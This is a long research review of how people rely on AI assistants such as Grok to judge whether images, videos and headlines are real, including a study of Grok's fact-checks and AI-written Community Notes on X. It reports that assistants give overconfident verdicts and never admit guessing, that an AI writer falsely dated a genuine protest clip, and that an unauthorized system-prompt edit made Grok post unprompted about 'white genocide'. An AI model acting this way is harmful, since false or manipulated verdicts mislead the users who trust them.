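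In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, some participants did a simulated flight task with a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the computer failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments in front of them contradicted the advice.

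Someone who shares a fake because ChatGPT called it real makes a commission error, and so does someone who dismisses a genuine photograph because Grok called it AI-made. Omission errors are harder to notice, as when someone learns from an assistant that a clip isn't AI-made and never wonders whether the caption has the right date. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) mentions a related finding about warning labels, that people may take a false post for true when it has no label. A tool that catches only some fakes can therefore make the others more believable.

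### When a person can beat the machine

Following an assistant is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a user correctly tells real pictures from fake ones 60% of the time, an assistant does so 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The 60% is a fair estimate for the user. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, cite earlier studies in which people scored between 58% and 89% on deepfake videos, and no better than 65% on still pictures of faces.

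If a user judges 60% of pictures correctly, an assistant judges 75% correctly, and their errors are independent, both would be right on 45 of 100 pictures (0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45). Only the assistant would be right on 30, only the user on 15, and neither on 10. The user's final score therefore depends on whose answer the user accepts for the 45 pictures on which they disagree.

| What the user does when they disagree | Pictures judged correctly, out of 100 |
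|---|---|
| Never follows the assistant | 60 |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 67.5 |
| Always follows it | 75 |
| Follows 80% of its good advice and resists 60% of its bad advice | 78 |
| Always picks whichever answer is right | 90 |

People are more accurate than the assistant only if they can tell when it is wrong. Without that ability, those who sometimes overrule it do worse than those who always accept its verdict. In these disagreements the assistant is right twice as often as it is wrong, so a user who rejects one in five of its correct verdicts must reject more than two in five of its wrong ones to be more accurate than the assistant.

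A single score for "trust in AI" would mix up the ability to follow correct advice with the ability to keep one's own right answer when the advice is wrong. Researchers therefore measure the two separately, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) has a rate for each.

The score of 90 is also optimistic because it assumes that the user and the assistant make errors independently. If the user were never right about a picture that the assistant got wrong, even perfect choices between their answers could not raise the score above 75. Among Liang and colleagues' crisis videos, Gemini did worse than usual on fakes that had already fooled five people, which suggests that the true limit is between 75 and 90.

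### Deepfake videos with a prediction attached

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) is still one of the closest tests of this. Participants watched ten-second clips of unknown actors; half of the clips were face-swap fakes. They used a slider to rate how sure they were that each clip was fake or genuine. They then saw a detector's estimate of the probability that the clip was fake, and could move the slider again. The detector had won a competition against more than 2,000 others.

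The 304 people recruited for this part of the study correctly judged 66% of the clips on their own and 73% after seeing the detector's prediction. The detector correctly judged 80% of the same clips, so the average participant would have done better by copying it. Participants who saw the prediction outperformed the detector only when the researchers averaged all their answers for each clip.

Participants reached 73%, exactly halfway between the two scores, by changing their answers on only about 12% of the clips. If their errors and the detector's were independent, they disagreed with it on about 40%. By that rough estimate, they switched in three disagreements out of ten. Following the detector in a random half of the disagreements would have given the same score, so they chose when to switch rather better than chance. They lost far more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by accepting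 wrong advice.

This was partly reasonable, because the detector had scored only 65% on the full set of 4,000 competition videos, and nobody in the experiment could have known it would do so much better on these 50.

Bad advice still misled people when the detector was confident. It gave a fake video of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake, and the share of people who identified the fake fell from 56% to 34%. For a fake of Vladimir Putin it gave 8%, and the share fell from 70% to 55%. Many people gave up a correct answer after seeing the detector's estimate, even though they could consider whether these men speak English or would say such things, and the detector could not.

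### A wrong verdict moves people too

A chatbot is a different kind of adviser because it gives reasons along with its answer. In the first large experiment on chatbot fact-checks, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines with pictures, half of them true. Some participants saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, under each headline. Others could click to reveal it, saw a fact-check by humans, or saw no fact-check. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

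The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a change too small to distinguish from no effect.

ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about 13. The human fact-checks had worked mainly by making people believe true headlines more, and ChatGPT seldom gave anyone a reason to do that. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people respond worse to a machine than to a person who gives the same answer.

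In the study, belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT's answer was uncertain.

He and colleagues repeated the exercise with a much better assistant. Their chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and consulted fact-checking sites where possible. The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the version and the type of headline. In two studies with 705 Americans in total, people rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot and then rated their trust again. The table shows the average change in trust.

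| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose after a correct confirmation. It was harder to persuade people that a false headline was true, which suggests that they kept some judgement of their own. The chatbots made few mistakes, so the figures for wrong verdicts are less precise than the others. The drop in trust after a false accusation is the troubling result for pictures. If people respond to photographs as they do to headlines, an assistant that calls a real photograph fake can lower trust in it by about as much as a correct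 answer would have raised it.

Uncertain answers had opposite effects in the two experiments. Those from ChatGPT 3.5 raised belief in false headlines, while "Unverifiable" from GPT-5.1 lowered trust in them. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT 3.5 often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information, which reads like a partial endorsement. "Unverifiable" after a web search sounds more like a failed check. Neither kind of answer is harmless, since "Unverifiable" also lowered trust in true headlines.

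### Whether it matters whose assistant it is

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) includes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate. The effect was substantial, about as large as that of professional fact-checks in other studies. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment with over 14,000 people in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%.

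Democratic and Republican participants responded differently to a verdict when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

He and colleagues had found much less partisanship, although they had tried to produce it. They gave one chatbot left-wing instructions and news sources and the other right-wing ones. Most participants noticed the slant, but it made little difference to how much a verdict swayed them. The exception was when a true headline was far from a participant's own politics. In that case, a chatbot that also seemed politically distant was less convincing than a moderate one.

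This may be because people respond more to an assistant's reputation than to the slant of its answers. Grok has a famous owner and a political image, whereas the chatbots in He and colleagues' study were unknown, and nobody told participants outright that the chatbots were partisan. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on 2,144 Americans who each held a mistaken belief about economic policy. ChatGPT was less able to correct them when they had first read that it was biased against their party.

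The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which fact-checks worked especially well on Republicans when an AI had done them, so partisanship doesn't always make AI less persuasive. People may still see AI in general as neutral, even as they come to associate particular products with a political side.

People who distrust an assistant for political reasons resist its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones. This protects them from some errors, but it isn't the skill needed in the 60/75 example, because knowing an assistant's politics does very little to help someone tell whether it has misjudged a particular photograph of a flood.

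### Current assistants, with pictures and video

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, had 80 people discuss news pictures and their headlines with GPT-4o. To make the task hard, they used true stories that seemed implausible, such as Donald Trump working at McDonald's, and fabricated ones that seemed likely. Participants judged correctly about 60% of the time before a three-round conversation about a picture and about 90% of the time afterwards.

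This is the most encouraging result in the field, but it depended on an assistant that was almost always right. The researchers had chosen a set-up with web search, the image and detailed instructions, which scored 100% in their own trials. Without search, the same set-up scored 43%. The experiment shows that an accurate assistant can persuade most people who start out wrong, but an inaccurate one might be just as persuasive.

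Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They gave 917 people in Britain and the United States factual questions about YouTube videos on three subjects, including the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant running on Gemini 3 Flash. For some of the people with the assistant, it was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

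People could choose whether to watch the relevant part of a video, and the assistant affected their accuracy far more when they hadn't watched it. Compared with having no assistant, the deceiving assistant lowered accuracy by 29 to 32 percentage points, to about 20%, when people hadn't watched that part, and by 5 to 9 points when they had. The helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points when they hadn't watched it and by 3 to 7 points when they had.

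Some of this gap may reflect differences between people who chose to watch and those who didn't. Still, looking at the source seems likely to protect people, and this is the best evidence that it does. The protection is probably weaker when the question is whether a video is real. In this experiment, anyone could find the right answer by watching the video. A good fake doesn't show that it is fake, and watching it closely may be what convinced the person it was real.

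Participants gave no sign of knowing that anything had gone wrong. They rated their confidence at around 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceiving one.

### Do reasons help?

An assistant's explanation could, in principle, help a user decide when to disbelieve its verdict. If the explanation mentions a sixth finger that isn't in the image, the verdict is probably worthless, but most explanations include nothing so easy to check.

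Kim and colleagues asked 19 models about portraits and collected a one-sentence reason for each verdict, 3,738 in all. The models often mentioned skin that was too smooth. When they did, they were right 24 percentage points more often than usual on AI-made portraits and 78 points less often on real photographs. The pattern was reversed when they used the words "natural" or "realistic". A user who reads that the skin is too smooth has mostly learned that the model chose "AI", which the user already knew from the verdict.

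A few details were more useful. Verdicts of "AI" that mentioned smooth skin were right 12 percentage points more often than those that didn't, but a user would need to see many verdicts to discover this. The assistants never admitted to guessing in any of their 3,738 reasons, although 49% of people who judged the same set of portraits said they had relied on feeling or intuition.

Links can mislead in the same way. Møller and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Aral in which references made people trust AI search more, even when the references were wrong or invented. A link helps users who open it, but those who don't may be worse off than if there were no link.

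Studies of explanations have often measured whether people like them. In *LayLens* (2025), 15 people used a tool that explains in simple language why a picture might be a deepfake, and 80% said they felt more confident about detecting fakes afterwards. All ten pictures that each person examined were manipulated, so the test could not show whether the explanations helped people tell real from fake. People would be worse off if they became more confident without becoming more accurate. However, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a machine's predictions or explanations did help people detect deepfakes more accurately.

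### Does stated confidence help?

A confidence score would be more useful than a reason if it were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but until recently it mostly wasn't. Kim and colleagues found that most of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and that several were greatly overconfident. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave an average confidence of 87.5% but scored 58.3%.

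The models released in July were much better. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, and it was 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong. For Claude Fable 5 the difference was 9.3 points. But a person who asks about one picture and sees "88%" still can't easily tell whether that is high or low for that model.

The direction of a model's usual mistakes may be a better guide. Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI-made portrait in the test but called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made. Its "real" verdicts were therefore never wrong in this test, and its "AI" verdicts would be right about 82% of the time if half of the portraits were AI-made. A user who knew that would accept "real" and look more closely at "AI". This kind of knowledge lets a person do better than the model without an eye for detail. But the rule applies to one model and one kind of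 picture. With GPT-5.5 and crisis videos, a user would need to accept "AI" and look more closely at "real".

### Do warnings help?

Chatbots commonly carry a reminder that they can make mistakes. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a stronger warning on 131 people in four small experiments. Some participants sorted pictures of faces and objects into real and AI-made, and others sorted abstract shapes. They did the task once alone and once with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written this advice themselves and made it much worse for a while. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice.

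People who got the warning did worse than people with neutral instructions. A likely reason is that a general warning doesn't say which advice is bad, so it can make people reject more of the good advice as well as the bad. When the adviser is usually right, this does more harm than good. Participants' trust in the advice also rose after the bad phase, with or without the warning, so they had learned little from the errors they had just seen.

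A specific warning works better, but it doesn't fully remove the video's influence. In an experiment from *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a deepfake that made a woman look guilty. Without a warning, 87.5% believed she was guilty. Among those warned that this particular video was fake, 56% still did.

Some of them may not have believed the warning. Others may have accepted that the video was fake and still thought worse of her, since a fake video doesn't prove that somebody is innocent. Either way, an assistant that correctly says "this is AI-made" hasn't removed the impression the clip left. It would probably do better to say what actually happened, if anyone knows.

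There is still little research on how people use the probabilities and expressions of doubt that a modern assistant gives when asked whether a video is real. *Fooling the Mind Twice*, a November 2026 experiment on deepfakes, lists detector probabilities, displays of uncertainty and explanatory feedback among the subjects for future research.

### Learning when not to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people can work out which assistants to believe, but only if someone tells them the right answers.

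Participants in these experiments first answered 30 hard two-option questions about science, logic, probability and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had the chatbot argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, then measured the effect of this track record in the fifth.

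When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had given four wrong answers in a row persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the four wrong answers did not make the chatbot less persuasive. It persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the chatbot that had always been right, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

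These questions were deliberately difficult, and people in an earlier trial had answered only 47% of them correctly, so participants had little knowledge to help them spot the chatbot's mistakes. People who ask about a convincing clip are in much the same position, and they usually get no feedback. A fact-check may appear a day later, but the person who asked Grok has no particular reason to see it or connect it with Grok's answer. People may therefore learn less about an assistant's reliability from years of use than from four conversations with an answer key.

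Chatbots that discussed a question were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer was correct. In another experiment, which did include feedback, participants relied on chatbots 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success. People who said they enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

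Jones and colleagues also point to a long-running dispute over whether people trust machines too much or too little. In some experiments people relied on computers less than was rational, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and in others they relied on them too much. Groh and colleagues' participants, who saw only a percentage, were mostly cautious, while people who talked to a deceiving chatbot or a consistently wrong one often went along with it. The tasks were very different, but the contrast fits Jones and colleagues' finding about conversation.

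As assistants improve, people lose more accuracy by ignoring them, and some people lose more than others. On Kim and colleagues' portraits, GPT-5.6-sol scored 92.8%, adults in their twenties 88.5%, and adults in their sixties 65.9%. A typical person in their sixties would gain 27 points by copying the model every time, and a typical person in their twenties about four. "Trust your own eyes" would be poor advice for the older group, at least with portraits. It would be better advice for crisis videos, because the students who watched Liang and colleagues' clips scored slightly above the best assistant.

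### Whether people stop checking

If an assistant is usually right, checking its answers is dull and rarely finds a mistake. People may stop checking, and may eventually lose the ability to. There is some evidence that people stop checking, but very little about whether they lose the ability.

Across all rounds of Møller and colleagues' experiment, people answered roughly 30% of the questions on short videos and 40% of those on longer ones without watching the relevant part. In the group whose assistant was helpful for two rounds and then began to deceive them, the third-round shares were 45% and 60%. Participants may have grown to trust the assistant, or they may just have been tired. Comparing their third round with that of people who had no assistant would help to separate the two explanations.

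Rani and colleagues tested their participants on new pictures straight after the conversations, without the AI. Participants judged about 60% of them correctly, the same as at the start. The assistant had changed their minds about particular pictures without teaching them anything they could use on new ones, even though part of its task was to point out visual flaws. Their accuracy hadn't fallen either, but four conversations in one sitting are far too few to weaken a skill.

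No published experiment seems to have followed people for months as they used assistants to check pictures, and then tested them without help. Such an experiment would need to measure whether they still look for an earlier copy, compare the place with a map and ask who filmed the scene, as well as how well they spot fakes by eye. Those habits are more valuable than people's eye for fakes, which was never very good, and someone who gets a verdict in a minute has less occasion to practise them.

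## Grok as a public fact-checker on X

X probably holds the largest public record of people asking an AI assistant to fact-check something. Since 7 March 2025, users have been able to tag Grok under any post, and it answers publicly in the thread. By March 2026, when Elon Musk was encouraging people to check posts with Grok, they could do so with a single tap. Three research teams have collected typed requests, but all three collections end before March 2026, so they don't cover people who only tap a button.

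| Dataset | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | February to September 2025 | 1,555,275 English requests for a fact-check from Grok or Perplexity, which also has a bot on X |
| Bobek and colleagues | 7 March to 28 May 2025 | 169,137 exchanges with Grok of every kind, in many languages |
| Wack and Warren | January and February 2026 | 47,899 requests to Grok that used one of four phrases, such as "is this true" |

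Renault and colleagues' count of requests comes from the September 2026 version of their study, which Wack and Warren cite. An earlier version gave the count as 1,671,841.

### Who asks

In that earlier version, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, less than half the 17.8% that Bobek and colleagues found for verification. Language may explain most of the gap, because Renault and colleagues counted only English requests, while 51% of the prompts in Bobek and colleagues' sample were in other languages. If the 7.6% is a share of interactions in all languages, the share among English ones would be roughly 16%.

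Most of Grok's replies on X reach few people besides the person who asked. Bobek and colleagues found that X showed the median reply only 44 times and that it got no likes, reposts or answers. A screenshot of a reply can still reach many more people.

They also found that 76.8% of users appeared only once in their sample. Some of these users may have tagged Grok many times that spring, and the data cover only Grok's first twelve weeks of answering in replies, when many people were just trying it out. Still, a person who rarely asks has little chance to learn how often Grok is wrong. Debate made up a larger share of requests from users who appeared more than once (18.6%, compared with 10.3% for the others), and verification made up a smaller share (15%, compared with 20.2%).

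People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity. The two bots often differ, so Republicans and Democrats can get opposite answers about the same post. In the earlier version of Renault and colleagues' study, the bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, while on 13.6% one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false.

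### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

To estimate accuracy, Renault and colleagues compared the bots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The result changed between versions.

| Version | Posts | Grok agreed with a fact-checker | Fact-checkers agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In the early figures, Grok did clearly worse than a second professional would have. Wack and Warren report newer figures in which the gap is 1.4 percentage points, far too small to detect with 188 posts. Articles that quote the early, lower agreement figure, as Bobek and colleagues did in May 2026, rely on a result that the researchers have replaced. The newer figure is for Grok 3 and may not hold for later models.

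The three fact-checkers, who chose between true, false and uncertain, disagreed often enough to limit how high any assistant could score. An assistant that always gave their majority answer, or any one of their answers when all three differed, would still match an individual fact-checker only 73% to 80% of the time. At 58% agreement, Grok therefore did about as well as another professional fact-checker would, and clearly worse than the panel's majority view.

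Simple agreement also treats all mismatches alike. Calling a true post uncertain counts the same as calling it false, although the second mistake does much more harm.

### Mostly claims, seldom pictures

Little of this evidence concerns pictures. In Wack and Warren's data, only 5% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic.

The 5% is probably too low. The researchers searched for "factcheck this", "fact-check this", "is this true" and "is this correct", so they missed obvious questions about pictures such as "is this real?" and "is this AI?" An AI model then classified each request from the text of the post, the question and Grok's reply, without seeing the picture. If someone asked about a video and Grok replied about the event, as it did with the burning ambulances in Golders Green, the model could easily have classified the request as being about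 a claim.

The share can be far higher under a particular post. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* examined 434 replies that tagged Grok under a post by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about the Los Angeles protests of June 2025. Nearly 68% fell into a group that included questions about whether Newsom's images were real.

Wack and Warren's 30,390 answered requests came from a one-in-ten sample, so the 5% about the authenticity of images and video means Grok answered roughly 15,000 such questions in two months, counting only those four phrases and posts that were still online. There seems to be no published figure for how often professionals would agree with those answers. Grok seldom recognised NewsGuard's Sora videos without their logo, so its near-parity with fact-checkers on posts in general shouldn't reassure someone asking about a video.

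Among the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. These verdicts could be wrong, but a second model's results give them some support. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge 600 of the requests without seeing Grok's answers. When it reached a clear verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The two models could share some mistakes, in which case these rates overstate Grok's accuracy.

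If the 51.4% is roughly right, people on X doubt true posts about as often as false ones. An assistant that always answered "false" would then mislead about as many of them as one that always answered "true". The balance could be quite different for pictures, which make up little of the sample.

Most of the answers also gave people very little to check. Only 30.4% named a source or linked to one, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no support.

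### Is Grok replacing Community Notes?

Unlike Grok's replies, a Community Note appears directly under the post, where everyone can see it, and only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. But of the posts that people questioned in early 2026, only 3.3% had a displayed note by October.

Community Notes also can't display a note confirming that a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts, and X's rules kept all of them hidden. If a photographer posts a genuine picture, Grok can tell people it is real, but Community Notes can only correct other posts that call it fake.

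Grok may be weakening X's more reliable check, Community Notes, by drawing volunteers away from it. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found evidence of this in a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about digital deception. They used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Over the next three months, note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect that people are using the bots instead, but acknowledge that their data don't establish a cause.

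The three-month baseline is short and includes an American presidential inauguration, which may have produced unusually many political posts to correct. Community Notes was also already in decline. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Volunteers might well tire of writing unpublished notes, although *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found no clear evidence that they are more likely to stay when X publishes their notes.

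Bobek and colleagues see Grok and Community Notes as complementary because the two rarely deal with the same posts. Of 69,157 posts on which people had tagged Grok, 11.2% had drawn a request for a note and only 4.9% had received a note. Posts with more Grok requests were no more likely to get a helpful note. This shows that most questions to Grok concern posts that Community Notes would probably never have reached. It is weaker evidence that Grok isn't displacing Community Notes, because the overlap would also be low if people had stopped requesting and writing notes once Grok had answered.

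In Wack and Warren's data, notes flagging a post as misleading fell by 17% from 2024 to 2025, while notes confirming a post fell by 40%, from 250,197 to 151,298. Grok may have contributed to the steeper fall. It competes most directly with confirming notes because it can publicly confirm a post, while those notes are never displayed. But yearly totals can't show whether the fall began before Grok's launch. The decline has not continued in 2026, as contributors wrote 119,819 confirming notes in the first nine months, slightly above the 2025 pace.

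Grok probably drew some activity away from Community Notes in the spring of 2025, though it is unclear how much. Activity was also declining for other reasons.

### AI writers

X has since opened Community Notes to AI, admitting the first AI writer in September 2025. Its rules let outside developers submit notes automatically, while human contributors still rate them. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator.

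The largest is X's own. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe this system, the Community Writer, which produced 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. It works in several steps:

- X collects posts that users have doubted, either by requesting a note or by asking "@grok is this true?" The largest feed has about 24,000 posts a day.
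- A model estimates which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note and drops most of the rest.
- Two Grok models research each remaining post and draft up to three notes each, unless they decide that none is needed.
- Other models reject weak drafts. For posts with pictures or video, one of them compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites.
- Human contributors rate the notes that get through. The system deletes those that seem to be heading for rejection.

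Asking Grok about a post can therefore help produce a note written by another Grok model. The screenshot comparison is especially relevant to miscaptioned media because a note that says footage is old must cite a page containing an exact match. This standard is much stricter than matching by description, which gave the wrong location for the Moroccan kitchen. Miller and colleagues don't report how many errors the comparison catches.

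AI writers have increased the supply of notes. The number of notes displayed daily, from human and AI writers combined, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the seven months to March 2026 by the think tank R Street Institute, found that 18.0% of AI notes were displayed, compared with 8.9% of human notes. These rates alone don't show that AI notes are better, because the two groups wrote about different posts. Human contributors can write about anything and produce many notes on cryptocurrency scams, while AI writers mostly choose from posts that users have already questioned.

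Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, reduced this problem by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes, but the AI was at a disadvantage. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI's notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which X's scoring penalises.

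Individual ratings modestly favoured the AI's notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically moderate raters scored them about 0.10 higher, and the advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters. When the same person rated both kinds of note on one post, the two tied 71% of the time, and the AI note scored higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons. Raters were more likely to praise the AI's sources and neutral language, but also more likely to say that its note wasn't needed, often because it had taken a joke literally.

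On posts about AI-generated content, the advantage was minimal or indistinguishable from zero. Li and Bakker suggest that their system lacked tools such as reverse image search or a SynthID check. Yet AI writers as a group are particularly active on such posts. The R Street Institute found that they labelled 39.4% of the posts they wrote about as manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for human writers.

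A "helpful" rating also doesn't show that a note is accurate. In Li and Bakker's data, raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, but raters can miss errors.

A draft note can also cast doubt on real footage, even if it is never published. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note saying that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The clip was genuine and new. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that human reviewers never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that has since disappeared. Some users publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI writer later corrected itself.

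Human review also delays notes. An AI can write a note within minutes, but volunteers still have to rate it. In R Street's data, notes that received a final rating waited a median of about six hours for it, whether a person or an AI had written them. In the simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable*, a small fraction of bad raters could also manipulate the ratings to keep helpful notes from ever appearing.

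So far, AI writers don't seem to have driven human writers away. From September 2025 to March 2026, human contributors wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, while monthly AI output rose from 93 notes to a peak of 8,109. The AI share has grown a great deal since then, and these figures don't cover how volunteers have responded.

Community Notes also increasingly relies on Grok. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), in which Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the notes written by humans cited Grok as a source. X did not yet allow AI writers when Grok quoted a note about the airport clip in June 2025. A note that Grok quotes today may come from another Grok model, or from a person who asked Grok, so it is weaker confirmation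 than it looks. Human ratings are the main safeguard against Grok treating its own earlier mistakes as evidence.

### Who can change Grok's answers

A company can change what its assistant tells everyone by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every question. In May 2025 Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had not asked about it. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to an AFP report carried by The Sun Malaysia. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, was especially concerned that Grok had mishandled sensitive questions after receiving instructions to give pre-approved answers.

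David Caswell, an AI expert, asked Grok who might have changed its prompt, and it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. This answer is not evidence against Musk, because Grok presumably can't see who edits its instructions. A model will produce a plausible suspect for the same reason that Copilot produced a plausible list of forensic tools.

People noticed this change because the posts were so out of place. An instruction that affected only answers about one politician or one video would be much harder to spot. Grok's answers to the same question vary anyway, so readers could take an odd verdict for an ordinary mistake.

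Mantzarlis (2026) remarks in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that Grok's errors have become bad enough for X's head of product to correct it publicly. When the head of product corrected Grok about the burning canals in Tehran, it repeated its mistake. This suggests that X had no quick way to fix a single answer, or chose not to use one.

Some evidence suggests that Musk's views don't shape most of Grok's fact-checks. Mantzarlis found that Grok still relies on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Earlier research had found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds. These averages over very many answers make a general slant towards Musk's politics unlikely for the period studied, but they could easily hide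 intervention on a few subjects.

Outsiders can examine Community Notes far more closely than they can examine Grok. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, along with the Community Writer's code and prompts. This let Wack and Warren find the exact setting in the code that prevents notes that confirm a post from appearing.

Researchers studying Grok's replies mostly have to work from the answers, which take some effort to collect. Bobek and colleagues searched minute by minute to get around X's limit on results. Wack and Warren used an export from a commercial monitoring service, and when they retrieved the questioned posts in August 2026, 11.5% were no longer available. Indicator runs a public tracker of the posts that draw the most requests. None of these methods will capture the answer to a one-tap check if it appears only to the person who tapped.

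Seeing the system prompt would help explain Grok's answers, but training and search results shape them too, and outsiders can't confirm that a published prompt is the one in use. A more practical check would be to ask Grok a fixed set of questions every day, as Full Fact did on other subjects, and to ask each one several times to allow for random variation. This would reveal a sudden shift on one topic, but finding out who caused it would still require xAI's records.

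## When it is reasonable to rely on one verifier

Someone who asks Grok about a clip can't inspect Grok's instructions or training, and often can't check the clip either. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means believing something because of another's judgment without being able to check that judgment.

Suppose Ana receives a 20-second clip of an explosion at a port. Her brother says it is real, and a colleague says it is AI-made. Ana has never been to the port and can't read the signs in the clip. She asks the assistant on her phone, the only checker she uses, and it says the clip is genuine. Should she believe the assistant?

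### Good reasons to believe in someone else's reasons

Depending on others can be reasonable. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) pointed out that he believed smoking caused lung cancer and that his car's carburettor needed rebuilding, although he had evidence for neither. He could have investigated any one of his beliefs, but not all of them. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to people who had done the work. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

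His condition is that the layperson must have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. If Ana knows that a friend at the port authority has checked the clip, her reasons are about her friend, not the explosion. They add nothing to the case that the clip is real, which rests entirely on what her friend found out. Ana's friend could in turn be relying on someone else, and so on, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

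Experts also rely on each other in this way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. This works because someone did each part of the job.

Ana seldom knows whether the chain of sources behind the assistant's answer ends in evidence. If the assistant repeated a fact-check, the chain ends with the person who compared the buildings. If it judged the clip by the look of the smoke, it may have had very little evidence. If it repeated posts by people who had asked an assistant, the chain may be circular.

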